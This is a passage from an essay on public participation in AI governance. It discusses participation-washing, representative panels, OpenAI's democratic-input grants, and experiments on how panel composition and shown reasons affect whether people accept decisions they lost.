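Companies also have a motive to use participation for display. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". It distinguishes participation as work, consultation and justice. People who label data or correct a system's mistakes contribute work, often without consent or pay. People who attend a workshop are consulted, usually briefly and on the designer's terms. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. The paper warns that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, experts may hold the workshops without considering what residents say.

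*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares this classification with Sherry Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks schemes by how much power they transfer to citizens. By that measure, a perfectly representative panel whose advice changes nothing ranks below an unrepresentative committee that can block a product's release. A panel's resemblance to the public is separate from its power, and a company can advertise the resemblance to distract from how little power the panel has.

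*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) quotes OpenAI's grant programme, which defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group deliberates and will "ultimately decide on an outcome". OpenAI's August 2025 consultation did not meet that definition, because participants judged responses separately and staff made the decisions. The company did acknowledge the danger of participation-washing when it announced the grants. The paper also reports that only one of the ten funded projects specifically sought out groups that a representative sample might neglect, namely disabled people and people in the global south.

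Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, paying people for their work, designing each consultation for its context and building genuine long-term partnerships. They doubt that companies can manage such partnerships well, because partnerships need constant attention while companies want products that spread cheaply to new places. A partnership with one community also can't show what a whole country wants, so it would complement a representative panel, not replace it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes partial progress using levels for how far an organisation has handed its decisions to a democratic process. With these levels, a company could say truthfully that a panel had advised it on one question and decided another.

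### What people accept

Whether people see a panel as legitimate affects whether they will go along with its result, though it is a separate question from whether the panel is legitimate. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, reports an experiment with 1,308 adults in Ireland in late 2022. They read about a fictional decision on a universal basic income of €200 a week. In some versions parliament decided alone, and in others it followed the recommendation of an assembly chosen by lot. The outcome always went against the respondent's own view.

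The table shows how much each kind of assembly changed people's ratings compared with parliament deciding alone. A change of 0.17 is about 60 percent of a standard deviation.

| Make-up of the assembly | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
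| 5 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A small skew removed about half the benefit or more, and a large skew in opinion removed all of it. Graduates reacted to panels with too many graduates much as other people did, so respondents were not simply hoping for more members like themselves. Germann concludes that organisers should always match panels to the public's views of the policy.

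Respondents may have judged small skews too harshly. If half the population are graduates, a fair lottery for a panel of 40, without quotas, would miss that share by at least 5 percentage points nearly two thirds of the time. An organiser who reported such a skew could lose much of the public's goodwill because of chance. Germann also told respondents the exact size of each skew, which people rarely learn about a real assembly. The Irish assembly whose recommendations led to the abortion referendum had too many highly educated members, but the Irish media hardly discussed it.

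Lafont discusses another survey, by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, in which people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they thought its members were like them. They wanted members who shared the trait most relevant to the issue, but they also wanted people from the opposing side. This suggests they expected everyone to get a fair hearing and did not assume that all the members would speak for them.

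Showing people the reasons for a decision may help the losers accept it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) with 181 Americans recruited through Prolific. The participants voted on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. An AI system had interviewed about half of them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The researchers told everyone that they had lost every vote. About half saw a display that placed interviewees on a scale of predicted support for each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences, while the others saw only the result.

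Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, although that estimate is less certain. Opinions on the proposals hardly changed. Among people who had been interviewed, trust rose by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt more invested in the process and so been more bothered by losing, which would be a problem for a company that hopes to win people over by consulting them.

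The researchers had fixed all the results in advance. They also chose which interviewees each person saw, so that average support on the display matched the announced outcome. The experiment shows that real voices can make people trust a result they had no power to change, which is what critics of participation-washing fear. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, and hearing their own recording reassured one of them.
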